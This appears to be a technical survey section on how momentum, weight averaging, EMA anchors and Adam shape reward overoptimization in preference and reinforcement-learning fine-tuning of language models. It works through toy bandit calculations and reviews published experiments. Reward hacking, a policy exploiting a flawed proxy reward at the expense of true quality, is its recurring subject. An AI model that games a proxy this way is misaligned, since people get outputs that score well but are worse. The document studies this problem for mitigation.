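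The simulation used ten responses, three with reward 1 and seven with reward 0. It set λ = 1, sampled one response per step, and trained for between 32 and 4,096 steps, with η equal to one over the number of steps. Each setting had 50,000 replicates. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the mean gain divided by the gain's standard deviation. With all responses equally likely at the start and η = 1/4096, the ratio was 0.045 at μ = 0.9 and 3.76 at μ = 1 − 4η, which is about 0.999. If the differences are roughly normal, momentum does better in about 52% of comparisons in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second. At η = 1/32, the fixed coefficient μ = 0.9 had the higher ratio, 0.127 against 0.072, but both were too small to matter in a single run.

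Momentum can also reduce the noise itself. Wang and colleagues show that a run with a smaller learning rate and a larger μ can reach the same expected logits in the same number of steps, with less variation between runs. In the limit of long training, this can reduce the variance of the objective by up to half. Halving the learning rate without momentum would give the same reduction but take twice as many steps.

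### A flawed proxy on the same line

So far the reward has been correct, so faster progress has been better. But the argument about the line and the proof of acceleration also hold for an incorrect reward. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Wang and colleagues, uses a flawed proxy r as the reward in their model and tracks a gold reward g that is not used in training.

If training starts at the anchor, the policy at step t is

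πₜ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( sₜ r(y) ), with sₜ = (1 − fₜ)/λ

The number s measures how strongly the policy favors high proxy reward. It starts at 0 and, without overshoot, rises towards 1/λ. Momentum changes only sₜ. Since s determines the whole policy, it also determines the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence, so every run traces the same gold-KL curve whatever its η, λ and μ. The result is the same with many prompts, provided each has its own logits, because s rises at the same rate for all of them.

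The slopes along the line follow from differentiating the formula for the policy:

d(proxy)/ds = Var(r)
d(KL)/ds = s · Var(r)
d(gold)/ds = Cov(g, r)

The variance and covariance are taken over the responses that the current policy produces. Proxy reward and KL can only rise with s. Gold reward rises as long as it is positively correlated with proxy reward among those responses, and overoptimization begins when the correlation turns negative. This can happen even if the proxy predicted gold reward well on the original model's responses.

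An example with three responses shows the effect. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy ranks the first two correctly but gives its highest score to the third, which is rare and has the lowest gold reward.

| s | Proxy reward | KL | Probability of the bad response | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
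| 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 1% | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 14% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 32% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.31 | 58% | −0.16 |

Gold reward peaks at s ≈ 1.56, where it is 0.607 and the KL is 0.36. Early on, the policy mostly shifts probability from the first response to the second, which raises gold reward. Later it shifts probability from the second to the third.

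With λ = 0.25, the optimum is at s = 4, far beyond the peak. With η = 0.2, ηλ is 0.05 and the theorem's limit on μ is 0.819. The next table compares a run without momentum, a run with μ = 0.8, and the extreme case where μ is so close to 1 that all past gradients count equally.

| Step | s, μ = 0 | Gold, μ = 0 | s, μ = 0.8 | Gold, μ = 0.8 | s, μ → 1 | Gold, μ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
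| 10 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 1.73 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 2.57 | 0.46 | 2.82 | 0.37 | 3.14 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 3.49 | 0.09 | 3.72 | −0.03 | 4.83 | −0.53 |

Gold reward peaks near step 10 without momentum and near step 9 with μ = 0.8. The difference is small because the peak comes when the policy has covered only 39% of the distance to the optimum, before the gradient has shrunk much. At step 20, gold reward is 0.09 lower with momentum than without it, but stopping each run at its own peak removes this difference. Heavy-ball momentum with the same η and μ would pass the peak just after step 4, because its effective learning rate is five times as high.

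The position of the optimum matters more than the speed. If λ is at least 0.64, the optimum, 1/λ, lies at or before the gold peak, and a run that doesn't overshoot never reaches the region where gold reward declines, so the momentum allowed by the theorem can only raise gold reward at a given step. With a smaller λ, the same momentum raises gold reward before the peak and lowers it afterwards, while the training objective improves throughout.

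### Extrapolating and averaging the logits

Extrapolation between two checkpoints also stays on the line. If the checkpoints have strengths s_A and s_B, the extrapolated policy has s = s_A + α(s_B − s_A). When checkpoint A is the reference policy (s_A = 0), α = 2 doubles s. This moves a model at s = 0.75 to 1.5 and raises its gold reward from 0.53 to 0.61. The same operation moves a model at s = 1.5 to 3 and halves its gold reward, to 0.30. For a given α, whether extrapolation from the reference policy raises or lowers gold reward therefore depends only on how far training has already gone.

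Averaging moves the policy back along the path. Halving the displacement of the fully trained model, from s = 4 to s = 2, raises its gold reward from −0.16 to 0.58. An average can also have a higher gold reward than both of the models that went into it. The checkpoints at s = 1 and s = 3 have gold rewards of 0.57 and 0.30, and their average, at s = 2, has 0.58. But the ordinary run passed through the same policy on its way from s = 1 to s = 3, and through a better one before reaching s = 2.

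These results depend on averaging logits. Averaging the probabilities of the reference policy and the policy at s = 4 gives a policy with a gold reward of only 0.11, the mean of their two gold rewards. Its KL from the reference is 0.80, where the policy on the line has a gold reward of 0.52. Averaging logits multiplies probabilities together, so a response that is very unlikely under either model stays fairly unlikely. Averaging probabilities keeps half of the 58% probability that the trained model assigns to the bad response.

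### What happens when momentum overshoots

Above the theorem's limit, a run goes past the regularized optimum θ* and s exceeds 1/λ. The policy is still on the same line, but its proxy reward and KL are both higher than at θ*.

The extreme case of equal weights has an exact solution. The distance fraction obeys

(t + 1) fₜ₊₁ = (2t + 1 − ηλ) fₜ − t fₜ₋₁

which is the recurrence of the Laguerre polynomials, a standard family of oscillating functions, evaluated at ηλ. In the example, f crosses zero between steps 28 and 29 and reaches its lowest value, about −0.41, near step 73. At that point s is 5.65 and gold reward is −0.76, much worse than the −0.16 at the optimum. The run then turns back and passes s = 4 again around step 152. It retraces the same policies on the way, so its gold reward at a given KL is the same in both directions.

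The overshoot weakens the KL penalty's protection. Without overshoot, a penalty with λ = 0.64 stops the run at the gold peak. In the extreme case of overshoot, λ would have to be a little over 0.9 to keep the run from ever passing that peak.

### A moving anchor removes the stopping point

So far the anchor has stayed at the starting policy. If it follows the policy as an EMA of weights, the restraint moves too. Let aₜ be the anchor's own position on the line, measured like s, and let the anchor absorb a share τ of the current weights at each step:

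sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η [ 1 − λ(sₜ − aₜ) ]
aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + τ (sₜ − aₜ)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap u = s − a between policy and anchor:

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ − ηλ) uₜ + η

For ordinary values of the constants, the gap settles at η/(τ + ηλ). The anchor moves τ times the gap at each step, and once the gap is constant the policy moves at the same speed. Both therefore advance by

ητ / (τ + ηλ)

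per step, without end. With a fixed anchor, τ is 0 and the speed is zero, as it should be at an optimum. When τ is much smaller than ηλ, the speed is about τ/λ, so a stronger penalty or a slower anchor delays the drift but never stops it.

With η = 0.2, λ = 0.25 and τ = 0.01, s eventually grows by 0.033 per step. The moving anchor makes almost no difference at first, and the policy still passes the gold peak near step 10. By step 43 it has passed s = 4, which it never reaches with a fixed anchor and no momentum. At step 100 it is at s = 6.1 with a gold reward of −0.84, compared with −0.15 for the fixed anchor. Averaging the anchor thus raises s, whereas an averaged copy of the model lags behind the run and has a lower s.

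Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive similar equations for ordinary gradients on a language model's weights. They approximate the KL divergence as a quadratic and assume that the gradient and the Fisher matrix change very slowly. Each eigenvalue ν of the Fisher matrix measures how strongly the policy responds to movement in the corresponding direction in weight space. In a direction with gradient g, the lag between weights and anchor approaches ηg/(τ + ηλν) smoothly if ηλν is at most 1 − τ, oscillates if ηλν is larger, and grows without limit if ηλν exceeds 2 − τ. In the bandit, the natural gradient makes ν effectively 1 in every direction. In a network ν varies, so a moving anchor slows movement in some directions more than in others, which can change the path.

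Some methods reset the anchor to the current policy at intervals instead of moving it gradually. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of every response by another factor of exp(r/λ), before normalization. After k rounds,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k r(y)/λ )

which is the optimum for a single round with a KL weight of λ/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this derivation. In the three-response example, four rounds with λ = 1 end at s = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the second round already finishes past the gold peak and the fourth arrives where a single run with λ = 0.25 would.

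Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, obtain the same accumulation for image generators and argue that an EMA anchor slows it but does not stop it. They add a second penalty that ties the model to its fixed pretrained version. In the bandit, adding such a penalty with weight λ₀ restores a stopping point at s = 1/λ₀ for any λ and τ.

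Under the equivalence with λ/k, two runs on the same line that have equal proxy reward must also have equal gold reward, even if neither has converged. Ackermann and colleagues compared a language model trained with λ = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps with one trained at a constant λ of 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the model trained with resets had a significantly higher gold reward, so the two runs cannot have followed the same line. They attribute the difference to resets steering training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less.

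### How real training leaves the line

The straight line depends on the natural gradient. With ordinary gradients, the path can bend even in the three-response example. At the start, the natural gradient moves the three logits by amounts proportional to −1, 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient moves them in proportion to −0.246, 0.230 and 0.016, because it multiplies each response's advantage by its probability. The bad response has the highest proxy reward, but its logit barely rises because the response is so rare.

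Following the ordinary gradient in very small steps, with no KL penalty, gives a different gold-KL curve from the natural gradient. The natural gradient reaches its peak gold reward of 0.61 at a KL of 0.36. At the same KL, the ordinary gradient has a gold reward of about 0.79, and by then the probability of the bad response has fallen slightly, from 1% to 0.9%, while proxy reward has gone up. The bad response still has the highest proxy reward, so it eventually takes over. Both methods use the same proxy and starting policy, so the rule that computes the steps can change the curve.

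Ordinary gradients helped here only because the response they neglected was a bad one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that ordinary gradients can neglect the best response in the same way. They construct a bandit in which the starting policy gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. With exact gradients, separate logits and a learning rate of up to 0.2, that probability first becomes exponentially small, even though expected reward rises at every step. The gradient that would restore it then nearly vanishes, and training can take exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the fall in time. Resetting the penalty's reference policy does help in their analysis, because each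 round can use a strong penalty.

When the path is curved, momentum can change the path as well as the speed. If the gradient changes little over the window that momentum averages, the run follows the same curve at a different speed. With a longer window, the average includes gradients from before the path turned, and these carry the run outside the curve. Averaging or extrapolating two checkpoints also gives a point off the curve, and its gold reward may be higher or lower than that of any model the run produced.

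A language model also has no separate logit for each response. Its responses share billions of weights, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to other prompts. The logits are a nonlinear function of the weights, so averaging two models' weights only approximates averaging their logits, and the error tends to grow with the distance between the models. Adam rescales each weight's step, which generally turns the update away from the direction of the gradient.

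Sampling noise scatters individual runs around the line even in the bandit, where only the average of the logits over many runs stays on it. This scatter can add KL without adding proxy reward. Combining high momentum with a low learning rate reduces the scatter, so it could slightly shift a measured gold-KL curve even where the underlying path is straight.

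## Implicit regularization: why the path itself might change

In the bandit, momentum moves the policy faster or slower along a fixed line. A network's path can bend, so the optimizer may lead to one solution rather than another even when the objective rates them equally. Researchers call this implicit regularization. Most of the theory concerns flatness, or how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. The optimizer could raise the whole gold-KL curve if momentum or averaging led to flatter solutions and flatter solutions exploited fewer of the proxy's errors, but both assumptions are open to doubt.

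### What a finite step adds to the loss

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow the gradient flow, the smooth curve

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

A step of finite length runs straight along the tangent and leaves the curve. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, finds a slightly different loss whose flow passes much closer to the points that gradient descent visits. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out the first correction. They added an unknown term ηf to the right-hand side of the flow and expanded the movement over a time η:

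−η∇L + η²( f + ½H∇L ) + terms of order η³

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and ½H∇L appears because the gradient changes along the curve. Gradient descent moves by exactly −η∇L, so the bracket must vanish, which requires f = −½H∇L. This is the same as −¼∇‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore stays close to the flow of a modified loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The second term penalizes regions where the loss is steep. It appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing gradient descent with the straight displacement −η∇L would show no difference.

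On a quadratic loss with curvature h, one step at ηh = 0.1 multiplies the distance from the optimum by 0.9. The original flow multiplies it by 0.9048 in the same time, and the modified flow by 0.9003. The correction raises the rate of approach from h to h(1 + ηh/2). This speeds up steep directions more than shallow ones, which bends the path. In the bandit, every direction has the same curvature, so the correction can't bend the path.

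When a loss has many minima, the correction can also change which one the run reaches. Barrett and Dherin used a model with two weights, f(x) = abx, trained on a single example (x, y). Every point with ab = y/x is a minimum. These minima form a valley, and the curvature across it at each minimum is x²(a² + b²). Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. A gradient descent step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²x²e², where e is the current error y − abx, so finite steps bring the two weights closer in size. The run therefore ends at a flatter minimum, with a smaller a² + b², than gradient flow would reach, and the effect grows with the learning rate.

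Barrett and Dherin derived the result for full-batch gradient descent at moderate learning rates. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the global minima or help a run escape from a local minimum. As a check, they added the penalty explicitly when training an image classifier. Test accuracy rose, which suggests that the penalty can help independently of the other effects of a larger learning rate.

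*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to minibatches, where the penalty applies to the average squared norm of the batch gradients. That average equals ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the batch gradients, so the penalty discourages regions where the gradient varies a lot between batches, as well as regions where the loss is steep.

### How momentum strengthens the penalty

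Momentum adds to the penalty because it uses old gradients. In the normalized form, the gradients in the average have a mean age of μ/(1 − μ) steps, and on a smooth path a gradient from k steps ago differs from the current one by about kηH∇L. Averaging therefore adds ημ/(1 − μ) · H∇L to the step's direction, which is the gradient of a further penalty (η/2) · μ/(1 − μ) · ‖∇L‖². Together with the η/4 from the finite step, this gives

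L + (η/4) · (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) · ‖∇L‖²

Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, proved the corresponding result for heavy-ball momentum. Once the first steps have passed, the run stays within order η² of a flow that moves 1/(1 − μ) times as fast, on a loss with the penalty

η(1 + μ) / (4(1 − μ)²) · ‖∇L‖²

At equal effective learning rates, momentum multiplies the penalty by (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), which is 3 at μ = 0.5, 19 at μ = 0.9 and 199 at μ = 0.99. Nesterov momentum evaluates its gradients further ahead, so they are less out of date, and the same calculation gives a smaller factor of (1 − μ + 2μ²)/(1 − μ), or 17.2 at μ = 0.9.

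The penalty's effect can still be very small, despite the large factor. At μ = 0.9, the penalty speeds up convergence along a direction of curvature h by a fraction 9.5ηh, where η is the effective learning rate. That is about 1% if the direction takes a thousand steps to converge and 10% if it takes a hundred. Momentum therefore changes the path noticeably only when its memory lasts for a fair fraction of the time some direction takes to converge.

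In the two-weight model, Ghosh and colleagues started four runs from the same point with the same effective learning rate and μ between 0 and 0.9. Runs with higher μ ended with smaller weights, as the theory predicts. They also trained four image classifiers at a fixed effective learning rate of 0.1, with all other regularization except batch normalization switched off. The highest μ almost always gave the best accuracy, but only by a small margin. On the CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy was 81.5% at μ = 0.5 and 82.4% at μ = 0.8. On the harder CIFAR-100 set, another network did slightly better at 0.5 than at 0.8.

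In their formula for minibatches, at equal effective learning rates, momentum multiplies only the part of the penalty that falls on the average gradient and leaves the part that falls on gradient noise unchanged. Policy gradients are estimated from a limited number of sampled responses, and where their noise far exceeds their mean, momentum should have little effect on the total penalty.

### Small learning rates and large batches

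*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* supports that expectation. Wang and colleagues compared normalized momentum with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum at the same η. Over a number of steps proportional to 1/η, the distributions of outcomes for the two methods differ by at most an amount proportional to √(η/(1 − μ)), which vanishes as η shrinks. After a run reaches a connected valley of minima, gradient noise can move it slowly along the valley floor over a much longer period, on the order of 1/η² steps. They proved that this drift is also the same with and without momentum in the limit of small η.

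They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on five text-classification tasks. The largest difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points, and neither method was consistently more accurate. In image classification, momentum helped only with large batches, where the best learning rate was high. Momentum's advantage disappeared when they altered the updates to reduce the effect of curvature relative to noise.

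These results are compatible with the factor of 19, since the penalty it multiplies is itself proportional to η. Fine-tuning a language model generally requires a low learning rate, so the small-η limit is probably more relevant to reward training. However, neither analysis covers Adam.

At high learning rates, another account competes with the theory of implicit penalties. During full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss, tends to rise to 2/η, the threshold above which each step overshoots further than the last, and then stay near it. With heavy-ball momentum the limit is 2(1 + μ)/η. At equal effective learning rates this is (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) times the limit without momentum, so the same factor that strengthens the penalty on steepness also raises the limit on sharpness. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this account, contrary to theirs, predicts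 that momentum leads to sharper solutions and worse generalization.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the direction of momentum's effect on curvature depends on batch size. They trained small networks on image classification and measured the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. With large batches, it settled near 2(1 + μ)/η for heavy-ball momentum and near 2(1 + μ)/(η(1 + 2μ)) for Nesterov momentum. With small batches (up to 16 examples in one setting), it settled near 2(1 − μ)/η for both.

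Andreyev and colleagues conclude that small-batch momentum favors flatter regions, which is true at a fixed η. But 2(1 − μ)/η is 2 divided by the effective learning rate. In their comparison, a run with momentum and a run without it reached about the same sharpness when their effective rates matched, though they followed different trajectories. Their results therefore predict that, at equal effective rates, momentum will not increase flatness with small batches and will reduce it with large ones.

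### Adam can reverse the sign

Adam also averages squared gradients, with a decay rate that this section writes as ρ (0.999 by default). Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, carried out the backward error analysis for full batches. While the gradients are large compared with the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, the modified loss is

L + (η/2) · [ (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) ] · ‖∇L‖₁

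where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The two fractions come from the two averages. When gradients shrink, old values in the numerator lengthen the step, and old squared values in the denominator shorten it. The denominator usually has the longer memory, so its effect wins and the bracket is negative. Adam then works against the reduction of gradients, which Cattaneo and colleagues call anti-regularization.

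At the default settings the bracket is 19 − 1999 = −1980, compared with −1998 without momentum. Raising μ therefore pushes towards flatness in Adam too, but it offsets less than 1% of the opposing term. With ρ = 0.95 the bracket is −38 without momentum and −20 at μ = 0.9, so momentum cancels nearly half of it. The bracket becomes positive if μ exceeds ρ.

In experiments with full-batch Adam on CIFAR-10, generalization got worse as the predicted anti-regularization got stronger. The formula behind that prediction omits terms that fade over roughly 1/(1 − ρ) steps, or 1,000 steps at the default ρ. Some of the DPO runs on Reddit summaries peaked after about 180 steps, too early for the formula to apply at that setting.

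### When the loss has no finite optimum

DPO's loss on a pair, −log σ(x), keeps falling as the margin x grows and never reaches zero. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the weights, x = w · z, where z is the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' features. If some w ranks every pair correctly, the preferences are separable, and doubling w lowers the loss on all of them. The loss then has no minimum, so the weights keep growing during training, and optimizers differ in the direction in which the weights grow. The constant λ in DPO only rescales the margins, so it doesn't create a minimum. IPO's squared loss has a minimum at a finite margin, which may help explain why IPO overoptimized less.

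On such a problem, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ₂ margin, where the margin is the smallest w · z over all pairs divided by the Euclidean length of w. Bohan Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that momentum does not change this direction. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) recounts that result and shows that Adam behaves differently. With a decaying learning rate and without the small constant in the denominator of its update, Adam approaches the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin, which divides by the largest component of w in absolute value instead. With the constant, the gradients eventually shrink below it and Adam ends up in the same direction as gradient descent.

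An invented example with two features, accuracy and length, shows how much this can matter. In the only training pair, the preferred response is ahead by 3 on accuracy and by 1 on length. Gradient descent learns to weight the features 3 to 1, while Adam weights them equally, and both fit the pair perfectly. On a new prompt, one response is ahead by 0.5 on accuracy and the other by 1 on length. Gradient descent's weights favor the more accurate response, by 1.5 to 1, while Adam's favor the longer one, by 1 to 0.5.

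In deeper networks, the outcome depends on how quickly the learning rate falls. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies Adam, again without the small constant, on networks of N layers without bias terms, with learning rates that fall as t^(−c). If c is above 1 − 1/N, Adam approaches the ℓ∞ margin as before. For c between ½ − 1/N and 1 − 1/N, the paper proves this only under an extra condition on the gradients. Below ½ − 1/N, a range that includes a constant learning rate for any network of more than two layers, no single margin describes every run. In this range, gradients shrink so fast that the large early ones permanently dominate the average of squared gradients. These early gradients fix the relative step sizes of the weights, so the final direction depends on where the run started.

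All these theorems describe the very end of training. At a constant learning rate and ρ = 0.999, Gronich and Vardi's formula predicts that the loss falls by a factor of e every 2,000 steps, and in one experiment they trained until it reached 10⁻²⁰. The DPO runs made a single pass of about 720 steps. In runs this short, the result that momentum doesn't change the limiting direction is weak evidence that the path is unchanged too.

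An exact result for linear regression shows that two methods can take different paths to the same endpoint. In *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, Sheng and Ali (2022) analyzed continuous-time versions of gradient descent and Nesterov's original method, whose momentum coefficient rises towards 1. In a direction of curvature h, the fraction of the distance to the solution remaining at time t is e^(−ht) for gradient flow and 2J₁(t√h)/(t√h) for Nesterov's method, where J₁ is a Bessel function, a kind of decaying wave. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 0.01, then when each method has covered 3.3% of the distance in the shallow direction, gradient flow has covered 96% in the steep one, and Nesterov's method has overshot by 13%.

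Regression on noisy data also resembles overoptimization, because the error in the estimated coefficients can rise while the training loss is still falling. Sheng and Ali compared gradient flow and Nesterov's method, each stopped at its best moment, with ridge regression, which explicitly penalizes large coefficients. They proved that the error is at most 1.08 times that of the best ridge estimate for gradient flow, and at most 1.60 times for Nesterov's method. These are upper limits, so they don't establish that acceleration is worse. But the error can oscillate over time with acceleration, and Sheng and Ali advise more care with early stopping.

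### Averaging and the doubts about flatness

Stochastic weight averaging, which Pavel Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the mean of the weights at several points late in a run. With a fairly high learning rate, noise keeps the run moving around the sides of a valley, and the mean lies nearer the middle. On a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, so averaging can't reduce it, but the loss is flatter around the mean. With curvature 1, a move of up to 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.055 from a point 0.5 away from the minimum, but by only 0.005 from the minimum itself. Averaging can reach lower curvature only if the valley's shape varies from place to place.

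Whether flatness matters is less certain. In the two-weight model, every minimum has the same product ab and so computes the same function. When ab = 1, for example, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is fifty times as sharp as the one at (1, 1). Similar rescalings exist in many deep networks. Measured sharpness can therefore change without any change in behaviour, which is all that a gold reward model scores. Cattaneo and colleagues, whose own argument relies on sharpness, concede that its connection with generalization isn't clear-cut.

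Gradient noise does not always lead to flat minima either. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) presents an exactly solvable model in which minibatch training drifts along a valley of equally good minima towards the point where gradients fluctuate least. If the noise in the training labels is uneven, that point can be arbitrarily sharp, even though much flatter minima exist. Switching to full batches stops the drift. This is consistent with the minibatch penalty above, one part of which depends on gradient variance rather than curvature.

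### From flat maxima to proxy error

Even if an optimizer finds flat solutions, gold reward benefits only if the proxy is more accurate there. Ackermann and colleagues offer the most direct argument that it is. They treat responses as points in a continuous space and call a pair of responses sharp if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K.

Proposition 3.3 connects flat weights to the rarity of sharp pairs. It assumes that the policy produces a mean response plus Gaussian noise Z with fixed covariance, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most κ per unit of distance. Suppose that no shift of the weights within some radius lowers the average proxy reward by more than Δ, and that this holds for shifts of the mean response up to a distance D. The slope of the proxy reward at the mean response is then at most

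G = Δ/D + κD/2 + κE‖Z‖

The slope must exceed K/δ somewhere between the two responses in a sharp pair. If K/δ exceeds G, no sharp pair can have both responses within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/κ of the mean, so the probability of drawing a sharp pair is at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r). A smaller Δ makes the maximum flatter and lowers this upper bound.

Proposition 3.4 connects sharp pairs to errors in the proxy. It assumes that the true reward changes by at most C per unit of distance, so it can differ by no more than Cδ within a sharp pair. If K is larger than Cδ, the proxy must be wrong about the size of the difference, and

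excess loss ≥ 2( σ(K) − σ(Cδ) )² · P(sharp pair)

The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's responses, minus the true reward's loss on the same responses. With K = 2, Cδ = 0.5 and sharp pairs making up 10% of all pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.013. A proxy that rated all responses equally would have a total loss of 0.69. Since σ(Cδ) is at least one half, the guaranteed error can't exceed half the probability of a sharp pair.

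The two propositions don't guarantee that the proxy is accurate. The first limits how common sharp pairs can be, and the second gives a minimum error for a given number of them. Removing the sharp pairs removes the error they force, but the proxy may be just as wrong for other reasons. A reward model whose reward rises steadily with length has no sharp pairs, yet a policy trained on it can still learn to pad its answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out flat but incorrect maxima, and that favoring flatness could cause reward hacking where these exist. They did not observe this in their experiments.

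The assumptions fit some tasks better than others. Language models choose discrete tokens, not points with Gaussian noise, and distance between texts has no obvious definition. For a summary, it seems reasonable that small changes in meaning should change quality only a little. In arithmetic, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so an accurate reward has to be sharp unless the chosen distance places those answers far apart. Flatness in the weights also isn't enough to ensure a gentle slope between responses, because the proposition gives a maximum for D but no minimum, and Δ/D is large when D is small.

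The argument does make a testable link to momentum. When training maximizes an average proxy reward J, the loss is −J, and gradient descent with momentum approximately maximizes

J − (η/4) · (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) · ‖∇J‖²

Ackermann and colleagues use an objective of this form to discourage reward hacking, and they choose the strength of the gradient penalty directly.

### Rival predictions

If momentum only changes how fast training moves along the same path, runs with and without it should have the same gold reward at equal KL. The flatness account predicts that a difference will remain. With matched effective learning rates, the run with momentum should have smaller gradients at a given proxy reward and a higher gold peak, and the gap between the runs should widen as μ or η increases. Momentum could have both effects in the same run, so that gold reward peaks sooner and higher.

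Momentum might slow the start of reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues observed in one run that the gradient norm rose as hacking set in. While gradients are growing, an average that includes older ones is smaller than the current gradient, so normalized momentum takes shorter steps than plain gradient descent. The delay might raise the peak gold reward or only postpone it, depending on what else the policy learns in the meantime.

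Large batches would be the best test, because the penalty theory predicts that momentum leads to flatter solutions there, while the stability results predict sharper ones. With small, noisy batches, both suggest that momentum makes little difference once the effective learning rates match. Momentum should also have little effect in Adam at its default settings, because it is already normalized and so hardly changes the long-run pace, and its push towards flatness is small compared with the opposing term. Averaging the weights for evaluation should reduce exploitation of the proxy, both because the average lags behind training and because it tends towards the middle of a valley.

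## Experiments that change momentum in reinforcement learning

When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, removing the usual momentum of 0.9 has made little consistent difference to accuracy, while raising it almost to 1 has improved accuracy slightly. In both cases, the runs rewarded correct answers and were also evaluated on them, so they show how momentum affects learning but not whether it makes a policy exploit a flawed reward.

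*Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2018) compared momentum coefficients on simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds per setting. It trained small networks with PPO or advantage actor-critic, a related method without clipping, using SGD with Nesterov momentum. The effect of the coefficient varied by task. With PPO, returns on some tasks were within 20% of the best at every coefficient. Very high coefficients nearly always made training diverge. However, the learning rate was fixed, so the effective rate rose with μ, and the divergence may have come from overly long steps rather than from momentum itself.

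### Taking momentum out of AdamW

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVR needs either AdamW's momentum or its separate step size for each weight. Removing the momentum leaves RMSProp, and removing the separate step sizes leaves SGD with momentum.

They trained three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems for about 270 steps and tested them on six sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent with responses limited to about 3,000 tokens, as in training, or to about 8,000.

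| Model | Token limit | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3K | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3K | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3K | 29.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8K | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

RMSProp beat AdamW in every row, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. But Mukherjee and colleagues tried two learning rates for RMSProp and reported the better one, while they tried only one for AdamW, so tuning could explain a gap of this size. Adding momentum to SGD lowered the mean for Qwen3-8B and Llama and raised it slightly for Qwen3-1.7B.

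The SGD comparison used a learning rate of 0.1 for plain SGD. For SGD with heavy-ball momentum of 0.9, it used the best result from learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Since 0.01 with momentum gives the same effective rate as 0.1 without it, a mismatch in effective rates is unlikely to explain why momentum did worse.

Most of the differences are too small to interpret. Two of the six tests are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, and the scores appear to rest on one answer per problem. This gives each mean a standard error of about 2.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The one large gap, 8.7 points for Qwen3-8B at the shorter limit, comes entirely from the AIME problems, of which the model trained with momentum solved 17 fewer. At the longer limit it solved only 4 fewer, so many of its answers were probably cut off at the shorter limit.

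The optimizers also differed in how many weights they changed. On the mathematics task, SGD moved only about 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 8.7% for AdamW. SGD exceeded the headline figure of under 0.02% in some runs, changing about 0.06% of Qwen3-1.7B's weights on the same task and 0.16% in a longer run on puzzles. Momentum had almost no effect on how many weights SGD changed, and RMSProp changed even more than AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that separate step sizes for each weight enlarge updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

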